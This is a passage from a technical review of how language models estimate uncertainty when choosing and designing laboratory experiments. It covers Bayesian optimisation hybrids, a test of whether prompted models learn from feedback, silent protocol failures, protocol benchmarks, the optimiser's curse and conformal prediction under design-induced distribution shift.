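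The first pool held 3,720 platinum-based candidates. Within six experiments, GPT-4 with the greedy rule and GPT-4o with UCB both found conditions with a yield above 20%, which is as close to the limit as the instruments could distinguish. The greedy rule ignores uncertainty, so this campaign provides no evidence that BO-ICL's uncertainties helped.

For the second campaign, the team built a pool of 360,000 three-metal candidates and left out iron, copper, nickel and cobalt, which experts would have tried first. Each catalyst took days to make and at least 12 hours to test, so they limited the campaign to ten experiments. Two starting experiments and eight rounds of BO-ICL produced two catalysts containing potassium, zinc, zirconium and molybdenum, with yields of 18.0% and 17.2%. The better one was still improving when its 12-hour test ended. Two OpenAI models, given different examples, arrived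 at the same metals in the same proportions.

These are useful catalysts that the published literature had hardly covered. BO-ICL's contribution is less clear, because the only live baseline was six random experiments from the first pool. The usual method, a Gaussian process, was not run on the same pool, so we can't tell whether it would have been slower.

### Using the model's stated confidence

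*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) keeps the Gaussian process but uses a language model to adjust its predictions. In each round, the language model outputs a promising region and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The program raises the average prediction for that region by c standard deviations and leaves the uncertainties unchanged. If the language model chose catalyst B with a confidence of 0.9, the prediction for B would rise from 66% to about 75%. Choosing A with the same confidence would raise its prediction by less than two percentage points, because the existing data already make the prediction for A more certain.

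In a laboratory search for an iron–chromium battery electrolyte, this method reached 90% of the best observed value within six rounds, while standard Bayesian optimisation and other language-model methods needed more than ten. But c is not the probability of any stated event, so nobody can check whether the model is calibrated when it gives 0.9. There is a proof that misleading advice can do only limited harm, but it assumes the advice is fixed at the start, and in practice the model revises its advice every round.

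### Writing candidates as well as scoring them

GOLLuM and BO-ICL choose experiments from a pool that people have prepared. An experiment generator can go beyond the pool, but someone still has to decide which of its designs to test. *Large Language Models as Generative Bayesian Policies*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, trains the generator to favour designs worth testing. As in GOLLuM, a Gaussian process learns from results using a language model's features. Its acquisition function then ranks candidates, and the language model is trained on pairs of them to make the higher-ranked one more likely. Over successive rounds, the language model generates more of the candidates that the acquisition function favours. On tasks in process chemistry, peptide design and molecular design, this method outperformed language-model-guided optimisation, Bayesian optimisation on features, and a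 combination of the two.

Training of this kind can make the effects of a calibration error outlast the error itself. With the correct uncertainties in the table, training on UCB would make the generator favour designs like B over designs like A. If the uncertainties were five times too small, the generator would learn to favour designs like A instead, and might stop producing designs like B. Even if the surrogate were later corrected, the generator would need further training before it produced them again.

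*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents the Large Discovery Model (LDM), which uses the acquisition function while the language model is writing and editing candidates. The surrogate scores the candidates, and the scores determine which ones the language model refines further and which ones are tested. The paper distinguishes exploration, which tests uncertain candidates that the surrogate can already model, from discovery, which introduces kinds of design that were previously out of reach.

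The surrogate's predictions are least meaningful when the goal is discovery. For a catalyst unrelated to anything tested, the Gaussian process in the earlier example returns the pool's average, 50 ± 15. This forecast is reasonable for another catalyst from the same pool but badly wrong for a newly invented family whose yields are all near 5% or all near 95%, and the existing data would not reveal the error. The LDM paper acknowledges that μ and σ are not a meaningful calibrated prediction for designs outside the surrogate's range.

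The LDM nevertheless performed well on three kinds of design. In improving programs that train a neural network, starting from a common baseline, it reduced the network's prediction error 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its own results. In antibody design, it reached an 18.2% lower (better) binding energy than the reflecting model after 200 evaluations, and was competitive with AntBO, a specialised Bayesian optimiser. In molecular design with several objectives, its set of best trade-offs scored more than 60% higher than those of either a language model or Bayesian optimisation alone. These results support combining the two methods, but they measure the quality of the designs, not the accuracy of the probabilities.

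### Do prompted models learn from the results?

All of these systems support the language model with a statistical procedure. A simpler approach is to paste the results so far into a prompt and ask the model what to test next. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, examined whether models prompted this way use the results at all.

The researchers used BioDiscoveryAgent, a system that looks for genes whose suppression strongly affects a cell. In each of five rounds, the language model chose 128 genes from more than 18,000, and the program looked up their measured effects. In a second version, the program shuffled the results before showing them to the model, so that each gene appeared with another gene's effect. The researchers still used the real results to count hits. If the model was learning from its experiments, shuffling should have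 reduced its number of hits. The table shows their figures averaged over five datasets.

| Language model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 (7B) | 28 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37 | 39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 54 |

Random choice found 30. Claude evidently had some information about which genes matter, but the experiments added nothing to it. Five runs per dataset may be too few to detect a small benefit, though a laboratory paying for four rounds of feedback needs a larger one.

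In BO-ICL, by contrast, GPT-3.5 seems to use feedback. Its typical error on the methane data was about 3.2 points when it had only ten results to draw its five examples from, and about 2.5 when it had 1,000. Predicting one yield from five similar cases may be easier for a language model than planning 128 experiments from a long list, which could explain the difference. Ramos and colleagues also found that BO-ICL fell to the level of random search when they assigned yields to procedures at random. This control can't show whether the model uses feedback, because they also scored the search by those random yields, and no method can beat chance at finding high values that are unrelated to the procedures.

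Gupta and colleagues then compared prompting with other ways to choose genes. One was linear UCB, which applies the upper-confidence-bound rule to a surrogate that models the effect as a weighted sum of a gene's features. Another was their own hybrid, in which the language model names a few genes and a program fills the batch with those genes' nearest untested neighbours.

| How the system chose genes | Average hits |
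|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 |
| Gaussian process | 48 |
| Random genes plus their neighbours | 48 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with a gene-similarity tool | 59 |
| Linear UCB | 84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet's genes plus their neighbours | 91 |

Linear UCB beat the prompted model on all five datasets and the hybrid on three. But using a statistical model does not guarantee success. The Gaussian process did slightly worse than random choice on four of the datasets, and its average was due to the fifth. Claude's suggestions were useful starting points, since replacing them with random genes cut the hybrid's hits by almost half. Linear UCB also beat the Claude hybrid on two of three sets of molecules, where a language model is less likely to have information about the individual candidates.

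*Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a study from an ICLR 2026 workshop, tests language models on a problem with no scientific content, finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function whose centre has been moved. The models did better than random search but much worse than a standard statistical optimiser, and combining a language model with the optimiser gave the best average result. Since prior knowledge could hardly help here, the models' lead over random search suggests that they made some use of feedback. This evidence is weak, because results varied widely over only five runs and a habit of guessing near the middle of the range could produce a similar lead.

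### Whether newer models change the picture

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the shuffling test, dates from 2024. Claude 4 Sonnet appears only in the later comparisons. On the four datasets where both were tested, it found slightly fewer hits on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58 against 63), although the older model had better search tools. These results show no improvement from one newer generation at choosing genes by prompting alone.

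Models from 2026 are far more capable than earlier ones, and there are signs that they can use data. In trials by Yuh and colleagues, Claude usually picked the true equation, which would be very difficult without using the measurements. But EPFL reports that language models choosing experiments directly had failure rates of 10% to about 80%, because they invented chemical structures, repeated earlier conditions or left the permitted range. These mistakes do not show that a model ignores its results, and a program can catch them.

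The shuffling test would establish whether any given current model learns from its results, and it needs no laboratory because the gene effects are already recorded. Even a clear pass would not determine the choice between catalysts A and B, because a model can learn from its results and still report uncertainties a fifth as large as they should be.

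## Uncertainty about whether a designed procedure works

When an optimiser picks a catalyst from a pool, chemists have already worked out how to make and test every candidate. When a language model writes its own procedure, nobody has done this work in advance. Its outcome model may assign a probability of 0.9 to a positive result if yeast needs gene X, but that figure applies only if the medium lacks lysine and the instructions contain no mistakes. The system therefore also needs to estimate the probability that the procedure works.

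### Feasible, valid and relevant

"The procedure works" can mean that a laboratory can carry it out (feasibility), that it measures what its author intends (validity), or that its result would help answer the question (relevance).

The two-flask test is feasible if the laboratory has the strain, both media and an instrument that measures cloudiness. But if the model's recipe for the lysine-free medium includes yeast extract, a common ingredient that contains lysine, the strain will grow in both flasks even if it needs gene X. The test is then feasible but not valid. If the model had instead written the test with arginine, a different amino acid, the procedure could be both feasible and valid, but it would show whether the strain needs arginine, which is not relevant to a question about lysine.

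Running the procedure shows whether it is feasible, because the technicians learn whether they can perform every step. It often doesn't show whether the procedure is valid. The bad recipe produces two cloudy flasks, but so does a good recipe if yeast doesn't need gene X. The result doesn't reveal a failure when one of the hypotheses also predicts that result. Some failures, such as dead cells, are noticeable because neither flask would turn cloudy, and neither hypothesis predicts that.

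The system can estimate relevance before the run because expected information gain measures it. But the likelihoods used in that calculation normally assume validity.

### Silent failures and controls

With each hypothesis at 50% and no failed runs, the gene X test had an EIG of 0.531 bits. Suppose 30% of runs fail because of the medium, and every failed run gives a negative result. The probability of a positive result falls from 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 if yeast needs the gene, and from 0.1 to 0.07 if it does not. The overall probability of a positive result is now 35%, so the entropy of the result is 0.934 bits. Knowing which hypothesis is true would reduce that entropy to an average of 0.658 bits, so the EIG is 0.276 bits, about half its former value.

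A positive result still justifies 90% confidence that yeast needs gene X, because failed runs never produce one. A negative result should lower that confidence only to 0.37/(0.37 + 0.93), or about 28%, but a system that doesn't account for failed runs will lower it to 10%. That system would do better to stay at 50% after a negative result, since its average logarithmic penalty would then be 1 bit instead of 1.05 bits.

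Its calibration record would show that something was wrong, since it forecast positive results half the time and got them only 35% of the time. But the record would look the same if every run had worked and only 31% of the hypotheses were true. A laboratory that accepted this explanation would lower its prior to 31%. Its forecasts of the readings would then be calibrated, but after a negative result it would give the hypothesis a 5% probability instead of the correct 28%.

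A control can separate the two explanations. The laboratory could grow a second strain, already known to need lysine, in the same two media. If that strain grows without added lysine, the problem is in the medium and the laboratory discards the run.

| Version of the test | EIG in bits | Belief after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.531 | 10% |
| 30% of runs fail silently | 0.276 | 28% |
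| A control reveals half of the failures | 0.306 | 22% |
| A control reveals every failure | 0.372 | 10% |

The last two rows assume that the control never raises a false alarm, and the beliefs they list apply only to runs that pass it. Even a perfect control can't restore the full 0.531 bits, because 30% of runs still provide no information. A control that misses half of the failures recovers less than a third as much information as a perfect one. This control would not detect, for example, a mislabelled tube of the strain without gene X.

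Controls also make it possible to score forecasts of whether a procedure will work. Researchers can check a claim that 30% of runs will fail silently only if the runs include controls, which show whether at least the part of the procedure they test worked each time.

Repeating a test helps less if the fault lies in the written procedure. After two negative results, a system that ignores the possibility of failed runs gives the hypothesis a probability of about 1%. If each run has an independent 30% chance of an accident, the correct probability is 14%. If there is instead a 30% chance that the procedure is wrong, both runs fail together and the correct probability is 26%. A procedure that a language model has just written is more likely to contain such a fault than one technicians have used for years.

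### Many correct procedures

Methods for estimating confidence in short answers do not transfer well to procedures. Nakkiran and colleagues measure agreement between samples, so scattered answers count as a sign of ignorance. But a laboratory can test gene X in many good ways. It can use flasks or plates, measure lysine chemically, or put the gene back and see whether growth recovers. If a model proposed ten designs equally often, each would make up only 10% of the samples, which would indicate low confidence even if all ten designs would work.

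The probabilities that a model assigns to individual words are also a poor guide to whether a procedure will work. They are low wherever several choices would work equally well, such as incubating for 24 or 30 hours. Averaging them can hide a fatal mistake, which may be a single wrong number. In a 500-word procedure, replacing a word of probability 1 with one of probability 0.01 lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities by less than 1%.

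*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about consistency. The team works at Benchling, which makes laboratory software for biologists, and built 149 tasks from changes scientists had made to published protocols while adapting them to new experiments. Nine models answered every task ten times each, and another language model graded the answers against a weighted checklist. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the others earned between 34.1% and 47.1%.

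GPT-5.6 Sol gave more consistent answers than Kimi K3, but their single-attempt scores were statistically indistinguishable. Kimi K3 scored higher when only the best of ten attempts counted, because its more varied answers included some better ones. The more consistent model was therefore not the more accurate one, but a given model may still be more accurate on tasks where its own answers agree. The ten attempts per task could show whether this is true.

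Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM* that disagreement with one published procedure can't establish that a generated procedure is wrong when there are legitimate alternatives. For some designs, a program can test any valid answer. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) does this for primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where a laboratory's copying reaction should start. Many primers would work, so a program simulates the reaction with the ones the model designed. In 14 further tasks, the model writes a complete procedure for assembling a DNA molecule, and a program checks it by simulation too.

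Researchers could easily measure calibration on Laurent and colleagues' benchmark by asking the model how likely its design is to pass. But the model would only be estimating its chance of success in the simulation, and Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark simplifies away laboratory execution.

### Thirty steps at 98%

Another approach is to divide a long text into parts and estimate confidence in each. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses one language model to extract claims of at most 15 words from an answer. A second model or a web search checks each claim, and a program converts the verdicts into confidences, then corrects those confidences using past results. If the user wants one number for the whole answer, the program takes the mean or the minimum.

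A procedure usually needs every step to be right. If each of 30 steps has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, even though the mean and minimum of the steps' probabilities are both 98%. The mean is a reasonable summary for a biography, since one wrong date leaves the other facts true.

Multiplying the confidences for each step is also unreliable, because errors are correlated. A model that gets the purpose of an experiment wrong may get many steps wrong at once. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) makes the related point that an unreliable reasoning step can carry over into the final text of a long answer. Suppose a model interprets the task correctly in 90% of procedures and gets every step right, while in the other 10% it gets each step right with probability 0.8. Its average success rate per step is 98%, so multiplying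 would predict that about 55% of 30-step procedures are entirely correct, when about 90% are.

If each of a procedure's 30 steps has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct can be anywhere from 40% (if no two errors ever occur in the same procedure) to 98% (if all 30 steps are always right or wrong together), depending on how the errors are correlated. A system can therefore be perfectly calibrated about individual steps while leaving the success of the whole procedure very uncertain.

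One could ask the model for its confidence in each step of a procedure and in the procedure as a whole. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) uses such a prompt as a baseline, requesting a confidence for each reasoning step and another for the final answer. But the prompt doesn't ensure that the numbers are consistent. A model could give 98% for every step and 99% for the whole, even though a procedure that needs all its steps can't be more likely to work than any one of them.

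Confidence can also become less reliable as a text gets longer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) examines this with long answers whose parts have known correct values, using the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed share of correct parts. For uncorrected word probabilities, this error rose from about 0.2 near the beginning of an answer to above 0.5 near the end. Corrections that group past parts by confidence kept the error much lower after the opening stretch. If protocols follow the same pattern, uncorrected confidence will be least reliable in the final steps, where the measurement usually takes place.

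*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to state their confidence more accurately. Each training pair contains the same claims with different confidences, so the model learns to adjust its confidence and not its claims. Users can then remove low-confidence claims, which makes a factual article shorter and more accurate. But removing a doubtful washing step from a protocol could ruin the experiment. Low confidence in a step is still useful, because it shows users where to consult an expert or add a control.

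Steps are also harder to check individually than claims, because whether "incubate at 30 °C" is a mistake depends on the experiment's purpose and the other steps. Shao and colleagues therefore have their system judge each step in the context of the request and the complete procedure. They distinguish wrong actions, wrong materials, wrong values, and steps that rely on something the earlier steps did not prepare.

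### What protocol benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks in this area test whether a model can write a procedure similar to a published one or find an error planted in one. BioPlanner (2023) is an early example of the first kind. *K-Bench* (2026) describes it as a way to automate the evaluation of protocol planning, and Shao and colleagues explain that the models it tests reconstruct protocols as pseudocode, a list of commands resembling a computer program.

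*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv et al., 2025) uses about 27,000 published protocols to test several skills. In the writing test, a model receives key information from a protocol and must write the full procedure. A program compares the embeddings of the generated steps with those of the original steps and counts sufficiently similar ones as matches. The ten models, all from early 2025 or before, reproduced less than 43% of the original steps. Giving the system access to the collection of protocols raised the share to 62%.

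Liu and colleagues conclude that the models left out more than half of the necessary steps, but a valid alternative procedure may not have needed some of them. The measure can also give too high a score, because a step with the wrong temperature shares nearly all its words with the original and would probably still count as a match.

*BioProBench* also reports Brier scores for models' answers to multiple-choice questions about doses, conditions and operations. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) gives the formula, which compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer matches the reference. The score therefore evaluates the model's confidence that it has picked the right answer about a written protocol, not that the protocol works. Liu and colleagues observe that the more accurate models also had better Brier scores, and describe those models' confidence as more reliable. But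 greater accuracy alone can improve a Brier score, so a better score does not by itself show better calibration.

Troubleshooting tests come closer to measuring whether a model can tell if an experiment would succeed. One is ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology tasks. Its successor in *LABBench2*, ProtocolQA2, has 125 questions and no multiple-choice options. To write a question, an expert introduces an error into a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous negative result, and describes that result. The model must then name the error. In BioLP-bench, models must similarly find the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. Four open models scored between 12.5% and 25% on it in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

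OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from 52 protocols that were not available online, with three questions about each. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports an 80th-percentile score of 36.4% among 12 experts with PhDs, and a lower score for every model. Those models are now out of date, but the experts' score shows how hard it is to diagnose a failed experiment from a written description.

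All three tests indicate to the model that there is an error to find, and ProtocolQA2 and TroubleshootingBench also describe the failed result. Researchers with a silent failure have neither clue. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would have doubted the procedure beforehand.

### Looking for errors that nobody has reported

Shao and colleagues test the harder case, in which the procedure may contain no errors. Their verifier, BioPRM, is a small language model trained on sound protocols and altered versions of them. It gives each step an error score between 0 and 1 and scores the whole protocol separately, so confidence in the protocol doesn't have to be calculated by multiplying the confidences in its steps. The test set has 2,649 protocols, about half of which contain an error. The researchers also prompt general-purpose models to judge the same protocols.

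The last column of the table, calculated from the published detection and false-alarm rates, shows how often an alarm would be correct if only 10% of protocols were flawed.

| Checker | Flawed protocols detected | Sound protocols flagged | Alarms correct in the test | Alarms correct if 10% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% | 89% | 49% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% | 81% | 37% |
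| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 43% | 57% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% | 54% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 5 flagged half of the sound protocols, so a protocol it flagged was only slightly more likely to be flawed than one picked at random from the test set, where half were flawed. BioPRM distinguishes flawed protocols from sound ones much better, but about half of its flags would still be wrong in a laboratory where 10% of protocols contained an error. A probability calibrated on the test set would need to be corrected for the laboratory's lower error rate.

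The test protocols are also short, with an average of 4.4 steps and a maximum of seven. BioPRM wrongly flagged 1.6% of sound steps. If these false alarms were independent, a flawless 30-step procedure would have a 39% chance of receiving at least one. Only 32 of the 1,304 flawed protocols contain more than one error, so the test shows little about how errors cluster. BioPRM was weakest at detecting steps that relied on something missing from earlier steps, finding 49% of them.

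The metrics that Shao and colleagues list measure discrimination or the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts, not whether steps with an error score of 0.2 are wrong 20% of the time. The researchers could calculate that from their existing scores, but only for errors that a language model planted, which may differ from the mistakes that models make naturally. They caution that checking a procedure's text supports expert review but does not certify that the experiment will succeed.

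A laboratory can also test an AI checker with controls. In *Known Good, Known Bad*, Lavinda (2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT a set of organic-chemistry results she had verified and five variants with deliberate errors. When asked neutrally to evaluate the results, the chatbot found three of the five errors. It found the other two after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. It also raised speculative concerns about the correct version.

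Six conversations are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the two late discoveries illustrate why a troubleshooting score can overstate how well a model would notice a problem unprompted. Lavinda calls this kind of check against known cases "calibration" and notes that calibrating probabilities would also require confidence estimates.

### Stated confidence and success in the laboratory

Chemists have carried out procedures that came with a confidence measure. MOSAIC, a system from Yale, divides known reactions into almost 2,500 regions and trains a specialised language model on each. *Collective Intelligence of Specialized Language Models Guides Realization of de novo Chemical Synthesis* reports that MOSAIC's procedures led to more than 35 new compounds. Briefly's *Collective intelligence for AI-assisted chemical synthesis*, a summary of the later *Nature* article, gives an overall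 success rate of 71%.

According to Lab Manager's *Yale Launches AI Platform That Generates Experimental Chemistry Protocols*, MOSAIC's uncertainty estimate indicates how closely a proposed synthesis matches the expertise of its internal models. Researchers can use it to decide which procedures to try first and which to review. The estimate is not a probability of success, and converting it into one would require comparing estimates with outcomes. Neither the abstract nor these two accounts report such a comparison.

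Synthesis also largely avoids the problem of silent failure, because chemists can analyse the product to see whether they have made the intended compound. In the gene X test, by contrast, nobody knows the correct result yet. A 71% success rate at making compounds is therefore little evidence of how often a model's measurement procedures would be valid.

A high expert rating does not show that a procedure works. In *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), which presents a robotic biologist, experts confirmed scores out of 100 for 376 written protocols. In two of the five scoring categories, each defect lowers the score by one to four points, so a protocol with a single fatal mistake could score 96. Sivakumar and colleagues note that they did not measure whether the models' advice improved experiments.

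There appears to be little measurement of whether a language model's stated probability that its procedure will work matches how often it does, especially for validity. A laboratory that already runs machine-written protocols could measure this with little extra work. Before each run, the system would state the probability that technicians will complete every step and the probability that all the controls will behave as expected. If it said 90% for the controls in each of 50 runs and they behaved as expected in only 35, the chance of a calibrated system doing that badly would be about one in 14,000. This assumes that the runs use different procedures, since 50 repeats of one faulty procedure would amount to a single failure.

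## How choosing an experiment biases the predictions about it

A check on 50 machine-written procedures would cover only the ones that the laboratory decided to run, probably because the system rated them highly. A system's predictions can be right on average over all its candidates and still be too optimistic about the one it recommends. The laboratory also never sees results for the designs it rejects, so it can't tell whether the system was right about them.

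### The best of ten equal designs

Suppose a system proposes ten equally good designs and estimates some measure of each one's worth, such as its yield. Each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. None of the estimates is biased by itself, but the highest of the ten will usually have a large positive error, and on average it is 1.54 units too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated its size for up to ten options.

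The table extends their figures to 100 designs. The last column is about intervals that reach 1.645 units either side of each estimate. These intervals contain the true worth of 90% of all the designs.

| Equal designs compared | Average overestimate for the top one | Its interval contains the true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% |

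When the system chooses from ten designs, its intervals are still right for 90% of the designs it considers, but for only 60% of those it recommends. If it chose from a hundred, which a language model can write almost as easily as ten, the intervals for its recommended designs would nearly always be wrong.

This happens even when the designs differ in true worth. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest of several unbiased estimates is never too low on average. The selected design's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best design, and its true worth is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true worth, is therefore at least as large as the best design's error. The best design's error averages zero because which design is best does not depend on the errors.

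The average overestimate is largest when the designs are equally good, reaching 0.85 units for three equal designs. If the three designs instead have true worths of −1, 0 and 1, the system picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 units on average. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 for this second case, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after learning of a mistake in their simulation.

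The effect is also smaller when the designs share errors. If the ten errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average overestimate falls from 1.54 to 1.09. Variants of one procedure probably share errors, since they rest on the same assumptions about the cells or the chemistry. Choosing among them therefore adds less bias. But a mistake in a shared assumption makes all the estimates wrong, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

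### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. Suppose that the true worths of designs like these follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the estimates have errors with standard deviation s. Bayes' rule then gives

corrected estimate = m + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (estimate − m).

If m is 0 and both τ and s are 1, the correction halves every estimate. The highest of ten estimates averages 2.18, and the true value of the design with that estimate averages 1.09, as does the corrected estimate.

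The corrected estimates have no optimiser's curse because they are calibrated at every level. Among all designs with a corrected estimate of 1.1, for example, the average true worth is 1.1. If worths and errors are independent across designs, learning that the other nine estimates were lower does not change that average. The original estimates were right only on average over all designs, and this weaker property does not hold among designs selected for their high estimates.

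The correction can also change which design ranks first. An estimate of 2.0 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.0, while an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, so the laboratory should run the second design.

This correction requires knowing m, τ and s, and Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from. If the true worths have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the system assumes 1, it will report an average worth of 0.86 for the experiments it chooses, when the correct average is 0.34. A Gaussian process makes the same correction automatically, since its predictions are posterior means, but it makes the same mistake if its kernel or noise level is wrong.

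Hierarchical models estimate τ from the scatter of the experiments' estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes one that can also shrink each experiment's estimate by a different amount. Estimating τ this way works better with a long record than with a single batch. In the example with τ and s both equal to 1, ten estimates would give a value for τ² with a standard error of about 0.94, nearly as large as τ². If a language model has just invented a new kind of assay, there may be no record of similar designs to estimate τ from.

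### Designs unlike the training data

The optimiser's curse would occur even if the system were equally accurate about every design. Its accuracy usually varies, and a generator that searches for high predictions tends to move away from the designs in the training data, towards designs where the prediction errors are larger.

Suppose a system says that each of 200 designs has an 80% chance of working. Of these, 150 resemble past experiments, and 135 of them would work. The other 50 are of a new kind, and 25 of them would work. In total, 160 of the 200 would work, so the system is perfectly calibrated. But if the laboratory wants novelty and runs only the new kind, its success rate will be 50%. Lowering all the forecasts by the same amount would not help, because the forecasts for the familiar designs are already too low.

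*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change feedback covariate shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of designs changes but the relationship between a design and its outcome stays the same. The shift involves feedback because the system used what it learned from past results to choose the next designs. Random noise in those results therefore affects both the predictions and the choice of designs to make predictions about.

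Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, built an artificial case to show how bad this bias can be. The past designs lie between −1.5 and 1.5 on a scale, and the new ones lie between 1.55 and 3. The surrogate predicts that every new design will reach the target, but only 41% do. Choi deliberately made the surrogate optimistic where the true values are low, so the 41% is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs.

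### Turning past errors into intervals

Conformal prediction puts an interval around any model's prediction without assuming a prior or a bell curve. In its simplest version, the laboratory sets aside some past experiments, for example 99, that the model did not train on. The laboratory records how far each prediction was from the result, sorts the 99 errors by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 12 percentage points of yield. If the model predicts a yield of 66% for a new catalyst, the interval runs from 54% to 78%.

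This works because, if the new catalyst comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Statisticians call such data exchangeable, meaning that every order of the experiments is equally likely.

The guarantee holds for any model and any number of past experiments, though a poor model produces wide intervals. But the 90% is an average over repeated use, so the intervals could contain 95% of the results for familiar catalysts and 50% for unusual ones. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails as soon as the model helps to choose the next catalyst. In Choi's artificial case, ordinary conformal bounds held for 41.6% of the new designs instead of the intended 90%.

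### Weighting the errors for a design the model chose

Fannjiang and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting past experiments unequally. A design's weight is the probability that the generator would propose it, divided by the probability that the process behind the old data would have produced it. Errors on past designs that resemble the generator's proposals therefore count more. The new design also gets a weight, and because its error is not yet known, the method treats that error as infinite.

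Suppose the 99 past designs each have a weight of 1 and the new one has a weight of 5. The total is 104, and 90% of that is 93.6, so the laboratory uses the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th. If the new design's weight is above 11, the past designs make up less than 90% of the total, so no past error is large enough and the interval has to include every possible result. The method therefore gives no useful prediction for a design that is much more typical of the generator than of the data.

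The weights are harder to compute when the laboratory doesn't set data aside. Different past results would have led the model to propose different designs, so each weight has to reflect what the generator would have proposed after training on a slightly different dataset. In general, this means training a new model for every past experiment and every result that the new experiment might have. For Gaussian processes and some linear models, one model per experiment is enough. Using separate data for training and for the intervals avoids the problem but leaves less data for each.

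The team tested the method on fluorescent proteins, using a dataset in which chemists had measured all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes. A model trained on 96 to 384 of these combinations then proposed a new protein with a probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). A higher λ more strongly favors proteins predicted to be bright. At λ = 6, a protein predicted to be one unit brighter than another is about 400 times as likely to be proposed. Over 2,000 trials per setting on the blue-fluorescence data, the 90% intervals contained at most 92.4% of the results, so they were not much wider than necessary. But the intervals widened as λ increased. With λ = 6 and 96 or 192 training examples, many of them covered the entire range of brightness in the dataset.

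In another test, on the protein shells of viruses used for gene therapy, coverage also stayed close to 90%. Almost no intervals were infinite for λ up to 4, but more than 17% were at λ = 7. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) applies similar weights to the same data to produce full probability distributions, which a laboratory could use to estimate the probability of any outcome, such as a score above some target. Coverage was again near the intended level with the weights and too low without them.

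Calculating these weights correctly requires knowing how likely both the generator and the old process were to produce each design. This is realistic for proteins, because laboratories often make the training examples by random changes with known probabilities. It is much less realistic for written procedures, because no one knows how likely scientists were to publish a given protocol over several decades. Choi suggests training a classifier to tell old designs from new ones and using its odds as approximate weights, but the guarantee does not strictly hold when the weights are estimated.

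Choi's own method uses the weights to calculate a lower bound for each candidate and accepts only those whose bound is above the target. In the artificial case, it accepted 16.7% of the candidates, and fewer than 0.5% of these acceptances were counted as false. However, 41% of the candidates were good, so it rejected about three in five of the good ones. Choi also gave the method the true value of the setting that determines the weights. When Choi estimated this setting from held-out data instead, most of the bounds became useless.

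### Many rounds, and choosing by the intervals

Fannjiang and colleagues' guarantee covers a single round of design, but a laboratory optimising a catalyst runs many. After each round, the laboratory retrains the model on designs selected using the model's own predictions, and the distribution shift accumulates.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that weights with the right guarantee exist for any such process. Calculating them involves summing the probabilities of the observed experiments over every possible order. With 32 past experiments and one new one, there are about 9 × 10³⁶ orders. Knowing how the generator chooses experiments reduces the number of terms in the sum, and the researchers reduce it further by considering only the most recent rounds.

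In a test on the fluorescent proteins, the one-round method fell below its target coverage in the second, third and fourth of five rounds, while the new method stayed above it throughout. The new method's intervals were wider only in those three rounds. With a neural network as the predictor, the new method maintained coverage for ten rounds, but some of its intervals were infinite. Limiting how far the generator could move in each round kept the intervals finite without losing coverage.

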